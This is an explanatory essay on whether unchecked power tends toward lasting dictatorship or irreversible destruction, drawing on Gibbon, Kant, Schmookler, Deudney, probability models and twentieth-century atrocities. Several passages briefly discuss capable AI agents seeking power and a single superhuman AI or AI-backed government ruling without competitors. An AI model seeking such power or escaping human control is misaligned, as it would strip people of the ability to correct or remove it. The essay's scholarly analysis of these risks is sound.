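# Does a world without limits on power tend toward dictatorship or irreversible destruction?

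## What does the claim say, and what counts as a limit on power?

A limit on power is anything that stops an actor from doing what it wants, or makes the losses from doing it too great. Constitutions and courts are limits, and so are enemy armies, oceans, epidemics and old age, though nobody designed those for the purpose. One argument in political theory, recently taken up by people who study long-term risks to humanity, is that such limits have restrained human power more than the goodness of rulers has. On this argument, a world that lost them would end in either lasting dictatorship or irreversible destruction. Lasting dictatorship here means rule by one person or a small group whom the ruled cannot remove or bind. Irreversible destruction means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The writer Daniel Schmachtenberger has given a recent version of this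 pair of outcomes, but most of the ideas behind it are already in Montesquieu, Gibbon, Kant and Acton.

### Three readings

Unchecked power is power that no other actor or institution can stop or remove at acceptable cost. In history it has always been a matter of degree. People who warn against it may have any of three things in mind:

1. The universal reading: every unchecked ruler turns destructive.
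2. The statistical reading: unchecked power turns out badly more often than checked power does.
3. The long-run reading: over a long enough time, a world without limits ends in one of two states that it cannot leave. Probability theorists call a state of that kind absorbing.

A single counterexample refutes the universal reading, and the English historian Edward Gibbon supplied a famous one. In *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), he called the years between the death of the emperor Domitian in 96 and the accession of Commodus in 180 the happiest and most prosperous in human history. He wrote that the emperors of those years governed by "absolute power, under the guidance of virtue and wisdom". It is fair to ask whose happiness he meant, since the empire ran on slavery, and Gibbon himself records that Hadrian, one of the five emperors, began his reign by putting four leading senators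 to death. Still, five emperors in a row commanded the army, answered to no institution that could overrule them, and did not wreck the empire.

This is consistent with the statistical reading. The same chapter describes the eighty years before the good emperors as an almost unbroken tyranny, under Tiberius, Caligula, Nero and others, with a short respite under Vespasian. The emperor's powers were much the same throughout, and the results depended on who held the office. Gibbon thought that the senate and the laws could display an emperor's virtues but "could never correct the vices". If he was right, unchecked power can be more dangerous without being worse on average, because outcomes vary more and nothing prevents the worst ones.

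Testing the statistical reading properly requires comparing many rulers, some with checks and some without. Economists have made similar comparisons for prosperity. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), a work on law and algorithms, cites Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Unbundling Institutions* (2005) for the view that constraints on politicians are crucial to economic growth. It also cites research on early capitalist Europe: where law kept rulers from seizing property, lenders took less risk, capital became easier to get and growth rose. But growth is a poor proxy for the absence of massacre. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rulers sometimes accept limits when doing so brings them loans or political support. Some of the countries with limited rulers may have had good prospects before those limits existed.

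A list of tyrants does little to support the long-run reading. It might show that a world without limits would enter one of the two end states, but not that the world would be unable to get out again. The long-run reading depends on the hazard, the chance per year that a regime falls given that it has not fallen yet. If the hazard stays fixed at any level above zero, the regime will eventually fall, so a permanent dictatorship requires something that pushes the hazard toward zero and keeps it there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a global government could last for an extremely long time, with no other states to compete against it and AI helping to hold its constitution in place. This is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that persists because nothing able to change it remains. No such government has existed, so the argument rests on the mechanism alone.

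*The Problem of the Concentration of Power*, a short forum post signed "Hazem", defines power as control of resources and assumes that it grows in proportion to what its holder already has, like compound interest. The post argues that resources run out, so the growth stabilises or reverses, and people eventually get free of any particular tyranny. The last step does not follow, because a ruler who already holds everything can go on ruling after their power stops growing.

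Gibbon's *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* offers an old argument that societies can recover from destruction. He conceded that violence can ruin law, science and trade, but denied that it can uproot the simpler arts, because each village and even each family can use fire, work metal, raise livestock and grow grain without help from a state. Italian farmers went on mowing their harvests after barbarians overthrew the laws and palaces of Rome. Gibbon attached a condition, "unless the face of nature is changed". It must have looked like a formality when the essay appeared in 1781, but a modern pessimist would question whether it still holds.

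### The kinds of limit

Rivals are the most obvious kind of limit. In the same essay, Gibbon imagined a conqueror from Central Asia who would have to beat the Russians, the Germans, the French and the British in turn, while they might join forces at any moment. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that a group can restrain a would-be dominator as long as no single member is stronger than all the others combined. The others must also actually join forces. Gibbon thought that a timely alliance could have stopped Rome, but the ancient world did not form one.

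Distance and terrain limit power by giving the weak somewhere to go. Gibbon wrote that if his imagined conqueror reached the Atlantic, ten thousand ships would carry what was left of European society to America, where the conqueror could not follow. Disease can defeat even an army too strong for its enemies. In 1802 and 1803, yellow fever destroyed much of the force that Napoleon had sent to retake Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and killed its commander.

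A ruler's death is another limit on power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes moments such as the death of a dictator as a major way totalitarian regimes have ended. But Rome shows that a ruler's death only creates an opportunity for change. According to Gibbon, after Caligula was murdered in 41, the senate acted as the head of a free state for forty-eight hours. Meanwhile the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops, had chosen Claudius as emperor, and the senate had to ratify their choice.

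The guardsmen also show that a ruler depends on other people's cooperation, since no one can collect taxes or hold down a province alone. Augustus, the first emperor, had paid his soldiers enormous rewards for one revolution, and he feared that somebody else might offer them double for a second. He also feared his fellow citizens' morality, because Romans had learned to hate kings. Gibbon believed that Julius Caesar provoked his own murder as much by displaying his power as by having it, and that he might have reigned in peace as a consul, but the title of king led men to take up arms against him. Augustus learned from this and ruled under republican titles. *Power and Leadership* (2018), a paper on the science of complex systems, treats the public's values more generally as the limit on how far leaders can go against laws and conventions. In Augustus's case, those values constrained his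 titles much more than his power.

The last kind of limit is the ruler's ignorance. A ruler cannot punish what he does not know about, and for most of history finding out was hard. The republic of Venice let informers drop written accusations into a carved lion's mouth. A government that relies on such a device has few other ways to watch people, so it cannot act on what neighbours choose not to report.

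Some limits on power are accidental, such as oceans, yellow fever, mortality and the division of Europe into rival states. People designed others, such as parliaments, courts and bills of rights. There are also limits in between. No one planned the Roman hatred of kings, but parents and teachers deliberately passed it on, and a federal constitution sets up rivals on purpose. Accidental and designed limits fail in different ways. A ruler can't abolish an ocean, but nobody guards it as a limit, and better ships can make it less of a barrier as a side effect. A designed limit can be as strong as its designers like on paper, but it is effective, meaning that it changes what the powerful do, only if people are able and willing to enforce it. The Roman senate kept meeting under Tiberius, but it was no longer an effective limit, and he used it to convict his enemies. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder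 of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has written an essay on whether designed limits could replace the accidental ones.

### Montesquieu, Acton, Gibbon and Kant

Montesquieu made the classic case for built limits in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). In Book 11, he argued from what he took to be constant experience that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" and to push his authority as far as it will go. His remedy was that "power should be a check to power", and he took England as his model. As he described it, the king could reject a law but not write one. The nobles and the people's representatives met separately, and each could block the other. The legislature could not stop the executive from acting, but it could examine how ministers had carried out the laws, and impeach them.

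Separate offices limit power only if the people who hold them have separate interests. Venice had one body to legislate, a second to govern and a third to judge, but all three drew their members from the same nobility, so Montesquieu thought they amounted to almost a single power. Kant later applied the same idea when he asked how to write a constitution that would work even for a "race of devils", provided they were intelligent, by setting their selfish aims against each other.

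Lord Acton's sentence is more famous but has less argument behind it. It comes from a letter of 5 April 1887 in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, part of a dispute about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy, wanted to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton answered that any presumption should run against holders of power and grow with their power, because historians must pass the judgment that no court could at the time. Then he wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." The first half is a version of the statistical reading and the second half a version of the universal one, and he offered no test of either. His examples were crimes he already had in mind, such as the report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. The maxim is defensible as a rule for historians, but people quote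 it as a finding, which it is not.

Montesquieu and Acton considered power within a state or a church, while Gibbon considered how power was divided among states. He argued that in modern Europe, even a tyrant untroubled by his conscience or his subjects would face some restraint from the example of other kings, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies, and his victim could cross a border and start again. Under Rome, victims had no such escape: "To resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly." Exiles therefore hardly needed guards. Gibbon's footnotes mention a Roman knight who tried to flee to Parthia, the rival empire to the east, but was stopped at the straits of Sicily. Tiberius thought the attempt so harmless that he did not punish it. In the later essay, Gibbon added that the happiness of a hundred million Romans depended on the merit of one or two men, whereas a continent with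 a dozen kingdoms and several republics could have a fool on one throne and a capable ruler on another.

Immanuel Kant considered the extreme case, a single state over the whole earth. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he preferred a world of independent states, even with their wars, to their fusion under one power. He thought laws lose force as the territory under them grows, so a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" that first stifled "the seeds of the good" and then fell into anarchy. In his account, every ruler would still like to have one, but differences of language and religion prevent it by keeping peoples apart. They live at first in hatred and later, as their principles converge, in a peace that rests on a balance among lively competitors.

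Kant only partly supports the long-run reading, because he expected world despotism to be dreadful but not to last. He reasoned that law weakens with distance. That may be truer of eighteenth-century government, which relied on couriers and clerks, than of government in general. If so, faster communication would remove the weakness he expected to bring the despot down.

### The extrapolation problem

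No ruler in history has been free of every limit. The Roman emperors came about as close as anyone, but they still faced substantial limits. Caligula and Domitian were killed by members of their own households, and four emperors, including Nero, died violently within eighteen months. Parthia and the German tribes remained outside Roman control. Even "absolute" rulers have therefore lacked only some limits, whereas the claim is about a world with none.

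The gap is a problem because the limits that remain can make a ruler either more moderate or more cruel. If Gibbon read him correctly, Augustus was moderate because he feared assassins and the legions, which suggests that a ruler with nothing to fear would behave worse. But Hadrian killed four senators whom others had judged fit to be emperor, and a ruler whom nobody could replace would have had less reason to kill them. Some of the cruelty in the record may have come from rulers' insecurity, and that part would shrink as the last limits disappeared.

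We could also make the opposite error and underestimate the danger from past cases, because one limit on power can replace another. When the Roman senate could no longer remove a bad emperor, the palace guard did it. If this is common, a society can lose several limits with little visible change, then change abruptly when it loses the last one.

Scale makes all this harder, because every dictatorship so far has been local, with outsiders who could invade it, shelter its exiles or outlast it, and every collapse has left survivors elsewhere. We can still learn from history whether rulers behaved worse as a particular limit weakened, and which limit brought a regime down. Extending those lessons to a world without limits requires a separate argument for each mechanism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a standard of proof for AI that applies equally well to the older cases. Under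 that standard, concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

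## Why might a world without limits end in dictatorship or destruction?

There are three separate arguments that a world without limits on power ends in dictatorship or destruction. The first is that competition weeds out societies that neglect power. The second is that people escape each of these outcomes by moving toward the other. The third, based on probability, is that a world that can fall into a permanent state eventually will, given unlimited time.

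### Selection for power

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984) argued that competition explains why civilisation brought so much war and tyranny when so few people would have chosen either. His explanation begins with farming. Hunter-gatherer bands had to stay small because they lived on what nature supplied, but farming societies could keep growing, and on a finite planet they eventually ran into one another. There was no higher authority to stop one society from attacking another.

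Suppose that several tribes live within reach of each other and all but one want peace. A tribe threatened by the aggressor can meet one of four fates:

- It withdraws to land that nobody else wants. This only buys time, because growing empires reach further. The British eventually reached even Australia.
- The aggressor destroys it. When the island of Melos surrendered to Athens, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent five hundred colonists to take their place.
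- The aggressor conquers and transforms it. In about a hundred years, the British turned the forested hills of central Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, into English-owned estates with Tamil labourers from India.
- It imitates the aggressor in order to defend itself. Japan industrialised after watching European powers carve up much of the rest of Asia.

In all four cases the aggressor's methods spread to more territory. The peaceful tribes can't carry on as before, which is what Schmookler meant when he wrote that "no one is free to choose peace".

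The process is slow and does not require anyone to love power. Schmookler compared it to the British moths that darkened over generations because predators could easily spot pale ones against coal dust, though being dark was never a moth's purpose. Similarly, a society might care mostly about religion or trade, but if it neglects its strength for long enough, a stronger society will replace it. Powerful societies also tend to provide decent food and public order because these make them stronger, so selection doesn't favour misery as such. But he warned that the people who benefit may be like a dairy cow, which is kept comfortable only until she is worth more as meat.

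Some of the premises are plausible. Given enough societies and enough time, at least one will probably try to expand. Population pressure is a weaker premise than it was, since birth rates have fallen across the industrial world, but Schmookler expected the struggle to continue after its original cause was gone. Once societies compete, those that want more power than they need have an advantage over those that seek only what they need.

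The list of four fates is more doubtful, because it leaves out alliances like the one Gibbon thought could have stopped Rome. Schmookler could count an alliance as imitation, since the allies become a larger power. He seems to lean towards this view in a footnote, where he writes that long confrontation with Rome led peoples along the Rhine and the upper Danube to form the federations of the Franks and the Alamanni. But if every successful defence is imitation, it is hard to think of a course of events that would count against the theory.

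Successful imitation also creates a limit, because two societies that can each defeat an invasion by the other hold each other in check. The parable therefore explains why everybody ends up armed, but not why anybody ends up ruling everybody else. Dictatorship follows only if centralised societies also beat looser ones. Schmookler believed that they generally do, though he listed ignorance, poor motivation and stagnation among the drawbacks of centralisation. For the parable to end in destruction, the arms race must have no ceiling. Schmookler argued for this more directly, saying that the power a society needs to survive keeps rising, so that even ancient Rome could not hold out today in one of the world's weaker regions. Nothing in the process stops that rise before weapons can kill everyone.

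Restraint also sometimes helps a state gain or keep power. Schmookler noted that the Romans found it easier to hold their provinces when they tolerated local customs, and that Machiavelli thought Florence would have ruled Tuscany if it had treated its neighbours more gently. Chinese culture absorbed the Mongols after they conquered China. Conquerors remade the societies they ruled mostly when they were far more powerful than those societies. So selection for power isn't the same as selection for cruelty, and Schmookler claimed only that selection for power was one very important force among several.

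### What has held competition back

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, tried to explain why so much else has survived if competition is this destructive. He generalised the problem from tribes to any contest in which competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or drop out. In the end, they have all lost something they valued, and nobody is ahead. He called this a multipolar trap. In one of his examples, rats on an island have time for art until their numbers outgrow the food supply. Rats that give up art to scavenge more are then less likely to starve, and after some generations no artists are left.

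Alexander listed four things that have kept such contests from consuming everything. While resources are plentiful, a competitor can spend effort on art or kindness and still survive. The human body has limits, so a slaveholder who denies his slaves food and sleep gets less work out of them. Many contests also reward competitors for giving people what they want. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract pickers, and a politician has to please voters. Finally, people coordinate by agreeing on rules and punishing whoever breaks them, as governments do through law and students do by shunning a cheat.

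Most of these restraints depend on circumstances that could change. If a machine picked coffee more cheaply than people do, the plantation would no longer need to attract pickers, and their wishes would stop influencing how it operates. People can deliberately strengthen coordination, but it works only while those who keep the agreement are stronger than those who break it.

The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that even a drop to 95% selfishness would give niceness a chance. A little goodwill does help people keep agreements, but generous people can also get caught in a multipolar trap. An employer who would like to pay higher wages can't afford to if his rivals undercut him. How selfish people are matters less than how much of a disadvantage they face by being good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay in his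 series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), treats the size of that disadvantage as an open empirical question. For example, if honest societies attract more trade and talent than dishonest ones, competition may spread honesty.

Alexander's essay also has an example that complicates the claim that there are only two bad endings. Building on a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he imagined a country with two rules. Every citizen must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks or criticizes either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys out of fear of the others. The country has no dictator and its people are alive, but the system could last indefinitely. Anyone who predicts "dictatorship or destruction" must either broaden one of those terms to include this case or accept that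 there is another kind of permanent bad outcome.

### Two dangers that feed each other

If uncontrolled competition is the problem, the obvious solution is an authority strong enough to stop it. Schmookler hoped for a world order that would "use power to disarm power", but admitted he didn't know what it should look like. Alexander's proposal amounts to Kant's universal monarchy with a better monarch. He wanted to install a "Gardener" over the whole universe, an AI far more capable than any human, with human values and no possible competitor.

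Attempts to prevent destruction may lead to dictatorship. In *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a two-part interview, Schmachtenberger argues that technology is multiplying people's capacity to destroy along with their capacity to create. He sees two likely results, chaotic breakdown and oppressive control that develops in response to the threat of breakdown. He calls these attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for states toward which a system tends from many starting points. An attractor need not be permanent, since a big enough shock can push a system out of it. As the title indicates, Schmachtenberger is looking for a third attractor.

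His argument is about how danger leads to control. Alexander covered the reverse when he described a trade-off between tyranny and lack of coordination. A single authority can coordinate everything but may turn out to be a Stalin, while people without a central authority stay stuck in every multipolar trap. Together, the two arguments describe a cycle. A frightened public accepts surveillance and emergency powers, and when it later throws them off, it also loses whatever was restraining the arms race. These swings could continue until one became irreversible.

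Carlsmith points out that Alexander calls the trade-off a hard problem but is then willing to "risk Stalin". Carlsmith finds a similar willingness in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thinks somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he does not advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips that AI developers depend on. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do. The same worry applies to Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which civilisation faces near-certain devastation unless it gives up its present, partly anarchic condition.

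One response is to ensure that the right people or machines hold the power. As Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's view, any sufficiently capable agent will seek power by default, so what matters is whose values win. Many political traditions distrust anyone who seeks that much power, whatever their intentions, and Carlsmith thinks this distrust deserves weight. He also doubts that all capable agents want to rule to the same degree. Someone whose desires are nearly satisfied gains little from more resources, and accepting power that requires no sacrifice or wrongdoing is very different from trying to become a dictator. An authority built to prevent one catastrophe might therefore stop there, but its subjects would be relying on its character to keep it from going further.

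The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2007), in *Bounding Power*, had already argued that anarchy and hierarchy both threaten security, whether or not either causes the other. He held that insecurity comes from a lack of restraint on violent power. Nothing restrains your neighbours under anarchy or your ruler under hierarchy, so the two extremes are "fundamentally alike". In his account, the problem grows because anarchy is incompatible with security among people who can easily do each other serious violence, and the area over which they can do so has expanded over time.

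Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, notes that Deudney, too, distinguished accidental restraints from designed ones. As accidental restraints weaken, designed ones must do more to limit power. Deudney proposed an alternative to both anarchy and hierarchy that he called negarchy, an order in which the members restrain one another and none of them is master. His article *The Philadelphian system* offers the American Union from 1787 to 1861 as an example.

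The Union shows that states can live for decades under something other than anarchy or a single master. But it is a poor example of a lasting alternative because it broke apart in civil war, and its restraints never protected the people it held as slaves. Inoguchi objects that the book doesn't explain how the whole world could reach such an arrangement without a great deal of violence or an overly rigid hierarchy.

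Deudney's alternative exposes the main assumption behind the cycle, which is that any move away from anarchy is a move toward tyranny, and vice versa. But fear of nuclear war since 1945 has led to deterrence, treaties and inspections without leading to a world government. Tyranny also doesn't reliably protect people from catastrophe, since a ruler's mistakes do more damage when nobody can overrule them. If tyranny and the risk of catastrophe can increase together, it may also be possible to reduce both, and mutual restraint is one way to do so.

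### States with no exit

Neither competition nor the cycle explains why a bad outcome would be permanent. Schmookler came closest to explaining this when he wrote, "Given enough time, a force that is consistent and enduring becomes decisive." A simple probability model makes this idea precise and shows how much it depends on the force being consistent and enduring.

In this example, a world is open until it enters a permanent state. Suppose, using invented figures, that an open world has a 0.05% chance each year of entering a lasting dictatorship, a 0.05% chance of irreversible destruction and a 0.1% chance of entering a good order that permanently prevents the other two. Its total chance of leaving the open state is then 0.2% a year, so its chance of staying open for 1,000 years is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 13.5%.

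Over unlimited time that chance shrinks to zero. The eventual shares depend only on the relative sizes of the hazards. Dictatorship accounts for 0.05 of the total of 0.2, so 25% of worlds end in it. Another 25% end in destruction and 50% end in the good order. If all three hazards were ten times larger, the shares would be the same, but worlds would reach their outcomes sooner.

The model can also represent the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose that emergency controls halve the hazard of destruction to 0.025% but double the hazard of dictatorship to 0.1%. Destruction's share of eventual outcomes falls from 25% to about 11%, but dictatorship's rises from 25% to about 44%, so the combined share of bad endings rises from 50% to about 56%. With other numbers the controls would be worth having, so the decision depends on how much they reduce one danger and increase the other.

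All of this assumes that the hazards stay constant. Suppose instead that the total hazard is 0.2% a year for the first century and then halves at the start of each new one. The hazards add up to 0.2 over the first century, 0.1 over the second, 0.05 over the third and so on, so the sum never exceeds 0.4. The chance of never entering any permanent state is then about *e* to the power of −0.4, or 67%, even though the hazard never reaches zero. If the proportions among the three hazards stay the same, only about 8% of worlds end in dictatorship and another 8% in destruction.

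Even if the hazard of leaving the open state falls over time, every world may still eventually leave it. This happens if the hazard drops to a half of its starting value in the second century, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and so on, because the sum of the hazards grows without limit. About 22% of worlds would still be open after 100,000 years. A world has a chance of staying open forever only if its yearly hazards, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. The same test applies to a dictatorship's yearly hazard of ending.

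The results also depend on which states are permanent. The table uses the original constant hazards and varies only this assumption. If a dictatorship or a good order fails, the world becomes open again and faces the same three hazards.

| Assumption | Ends in dictatorship | Ends in destruction | Ends in good order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states are permanent | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| No good order is possible | 50% | 50% | 0% |
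| Good orders arise but eventually fail | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Dictatorships eventually fall | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Dictatorships and good orders both eventually fail | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The claim that a world without limits ends in one of two ways matches the second and third rows. Someone who is pessimistic about good government and also thinks every tyranny eventually falls is in the last row, and should expect only destruction. A dictatorship lasts only if somebody or something keeps it in place, whereas extinction is permanent without any effort.

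Nobody has measured these hazards, and they can't be estimated directly from local dictatorships and collapses. The long-run reading is true only if the hazards will not fall fast enough and no good alternative can last, and the mathematics doesn't establish either premise.

In a world with literally no limits on power, the premise that there is no good alternative to dictatorship or destruction is close to true by definition. An order that binds its rulers is itself a limit, so the only good order left would be rule by a benevolent dictator whom nobody could remove. This reasoning doesn't apply to a world that has lost its accidental limits but can still build others. A lasting good order remains possible there unless someone can show that every such order eventually fails.

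## What have rulers without checks at home done?

Several rulers who faced no effective limits at home caused millions of deaths. Others governed no worse than many rulers who did face limits. How unchecked power does harm is easiest to see in the catastrophes, but we also need to look at the calmer cases to tell how much the lack of checks contributed.

### Four catastrophes

In 1885, foreign governments recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. As Belgium's constitutional monarch he could not act without his ministers, but in the Congo he ruled by decree, and no parliament or independent court could overrule him. From the 1890s, his officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough, and some soldiers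 cut off hands to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges.

Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the death toll range from about 3 million to more than 20 million. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild estimated that the population fell by around 10 million, or half, but his figure runs to 1920 and includes losses from disease, hunger and a falling birth rate. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) addresses whether to call it genocide, which historians still dispute. Nobody in the Congo could overrule Leopold, but he needed money and respectability elsewhere. In 1890 the Belgian state lent him 25 million francs in return for an option to annex the territory. Missionaries and a British consul later documented the abuses, campaigners in Britain and the United States turned public opinion against him, and Belgium took over the Congo in 1908.

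Joseph Stalin had defeated his rivals in the Soviet Communist Party by the end of the 1920s, and the party had already suppressed every other party and the independent press. He forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Most estimates of the deaths in the famine of the early 1930s lie between 5 and 9 million, with the heaviest losses in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The government kept exporting grain, and in January 1933 it barred starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the neighbouring Kuban region to look for food.

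In the terror of 1937 and 1938, the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions. Estimates that include deaths in custody go as high as 1.2 million. The victims included 98 of the 139 members and candidate members of the party's Central Committee elected in 1934, the body that on paper could have removed Stalin. He still depended on harvests and on a working army and administration. The famine eased after the government lowered its demands for grain and the 1933 harvest came in. Stalin called off the mass arrests himself in late 1938 and later had his police chief shot. He ruled until he died in 1953, and within weeks his successors began releasing prisoners.

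Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state set its share of the grain according to those false reports. Estimates of the resulting deaths run from about 15 million to 55 million. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen puts the figure at nearly 30 million and points out that the policies went uncorrected for three years. He blames the lack of opposition parties, a free press and multiparty elections.

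In the summer of 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed Peng and punished others who agreed with him, which gave officials even more reason to report good news. The party leadership eventually retreated from the policy, and in early 1962 Mao criticised himself before about seven thousand officials. His colleagues could still restrain him, but they did not remove him. A few years later he launched the Cultural Revolution, in which he brought down Liu Shaoqi, the head of state who had helped lead the retreat. Liu died in custody in 1969.

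The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, captured Cambodia's capital in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money, broke up the Buddhist monkhood and closed the borders, which left few places where opposition could form. By most estimates, between 1.5 and 2 million people out of about 8 million died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. The leaders also turned on their own movement. At least 12,000 people, many of them Khmer Rouge members, were sent to S-21 prison, and only a handful survived. No one inside Cambodia could stop the Khmer Rouge. Their rule ended when Vietnam, after repeated Khmer Rouge attacks across the border, invaded in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks.

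The limits these rulers still faced help explain how each catastrophe ended. The Congo also shows that a limit protects only the people who can use it. Belgium had elections, newspapers and a parliament throughout Leopold's reign, but the Congolese could not vote, and for years few Belgians took an interest in what he did to them.

### Better records, and how lists mislead

The five Roman emperors whom Gibbon admired, from Nerva to Marcus Aurelius, held absolute power but still had things to fear. In 97 the Praetorian Guard besieged Nerva in his palace and forced him to hand over the men who had killed Domitian. He then adopted Trajan, who commanded an army in Germany, and so gained an heir whom the guard would hesitate to challenge. The method of succession may also have helped produce good emperors. The first four had no surviving sons and adopted their heirs. The run of good emperors ended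 when Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his son Commodus.

Their record also looks worse from the provinces. Hadrian's armies crushed a revolt in Judaea in the 130s. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that 580,000 men died in the fighting, not counting those who died of hunger and disease. Modern historians disagree about the number but agree that the war was devastating.

Singapore is the usual modern example. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister from 1959 to 1990, and his party held every seat in parliament from 1968 to 1981. His government detained opponents without trial, one of them for more than twenty years. Yet the country grew rich and suffered nothing like the four catastrophes.

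Lee faced substantial checks, however. He held regular elections that his party could in principle have lost, and for most of his time in office Singaporeans could appeal from local courts to the Privy Council in London. The city depended on foreign trade and investment and on water from Malaysia, so his government would quickly have suffered if it had frightened away investors or provoked its neighbours. Singapore is therefore better evidence that a state can do well with weak democratic checks than that a ruler can do well with no checks at all.

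We can't learn how dangerous unchecked power is from the tyrants or the successes, because people picked both sets of examples for their outcomes. Suppose that ten of 100 unchecked rulers commit mass killing, and one of 100 checked rulers does. Someone who looks only at the killers will find that 10 of the 11, or 91%, were unchecked, even though 90% of the unchecked rulers committed no mass killing. To learn how much checks matter, we have to compare the 10% of unchecked rulers who commit mass killing with the 1% of checked rulers who do, and that requires also counting the little-known rulers who don't.

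Admirers of strong leaders also generalize from selected cases, but they choose the successes. Lee argued that authoritarian government helps development, and Sen objects that the argument relies on selected cases such as Singapore and South Korea. Botswana, a democracy, has had one of the best growth records in the world. Sen concludes from the wider statistics that there may be no clear relation between democracy and growth in either direction.

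### Comparing many rulers

Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with usable growth data, it compares average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. It tests whether the changes were larger than the usual swings in growth in those countries.

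"Do Leaders Matter?", a study of economic growth before and after leaders died in office, estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average, meaning better than about five in six leaders, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Among autocrats the figure was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where no party or legislature could contest the ruler's decisions. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference to growth. In China, one of the more dramatic cases, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

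But the average change in growth after leaders died was almost exactly zero. It was slightly positive after the deaths of autocrats and slightly negative after the deaths of democratic leaders, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that unconstrained leaders make more difference to growth, for better or worse, which is close to what Gibbon thought about the emperors. It doesn't show that autocrats are generally bad for growth.

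Even that finding is shaky. *Shrinking dictators* (Easterly and Pennings, 2017) notes that the original sample had only 22 democratic leaders. It also reports that the result reversed when Simon Johnson and others repeated the analysis with a later edition of the same growth data, with democratic leaders mattering and autocrats not. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) found more broadly that growth studies relying on annual figures are less robust when statisticians revise the data.

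Identifying the good autocrats is harder still. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings 2020) estimated how much 650 leaders who had served at least three years contributed to growth, and could distinguish the contribution from zero for only about 45 of them. The underlying contributions varied more among autocrats than among democratic leaders, but growth in autocracies is also more erratic for other reasons, so it is difficult to tell a skilled autocrat from a lucky one. Singapore, for example, also grew strongly under Lee's successor, Goh Chok Tong, so some of the credit Lee gets may belong to the country's institutions or location.

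Famine is a more direct test than growth, because governments can usually prevent people from starving if they try. Sen claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. In his account, famine mostly kills the poor, who lack the money to buy food, so a government can save them by giving them paid work. A government that faces elections and hostile newspapers has a strong reason to do so. India had famines until the end of British rule, the last in 1943, and Sen says they disappeared once it had a multiparty democracy. Britain had a parliament and a free press in 1943, but Indians could not vote its government out.

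Critics dispute both the wording and the facts of Sen's claim. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) notes that Sen counts Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe among the democracies that prevented famine. If "democracy" includes that government, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Rubin, 2009) argues that famines have struck electoral democracies, and examines Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) finds that people starved despite a free press and a government that was paying close attention to food, and traces the famine mainly to worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom that government depended.

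Bihar is more damaging to Sen's theory, because India had the institutions that he says prevent famine. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) used it as a case against him. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2007) offers an explanation: a government trying to keep its political support may rationally do nothing if the starving contribute little to it. The same logic can lead an autocrat to prevent a famine that threatens the people who keep him in office.

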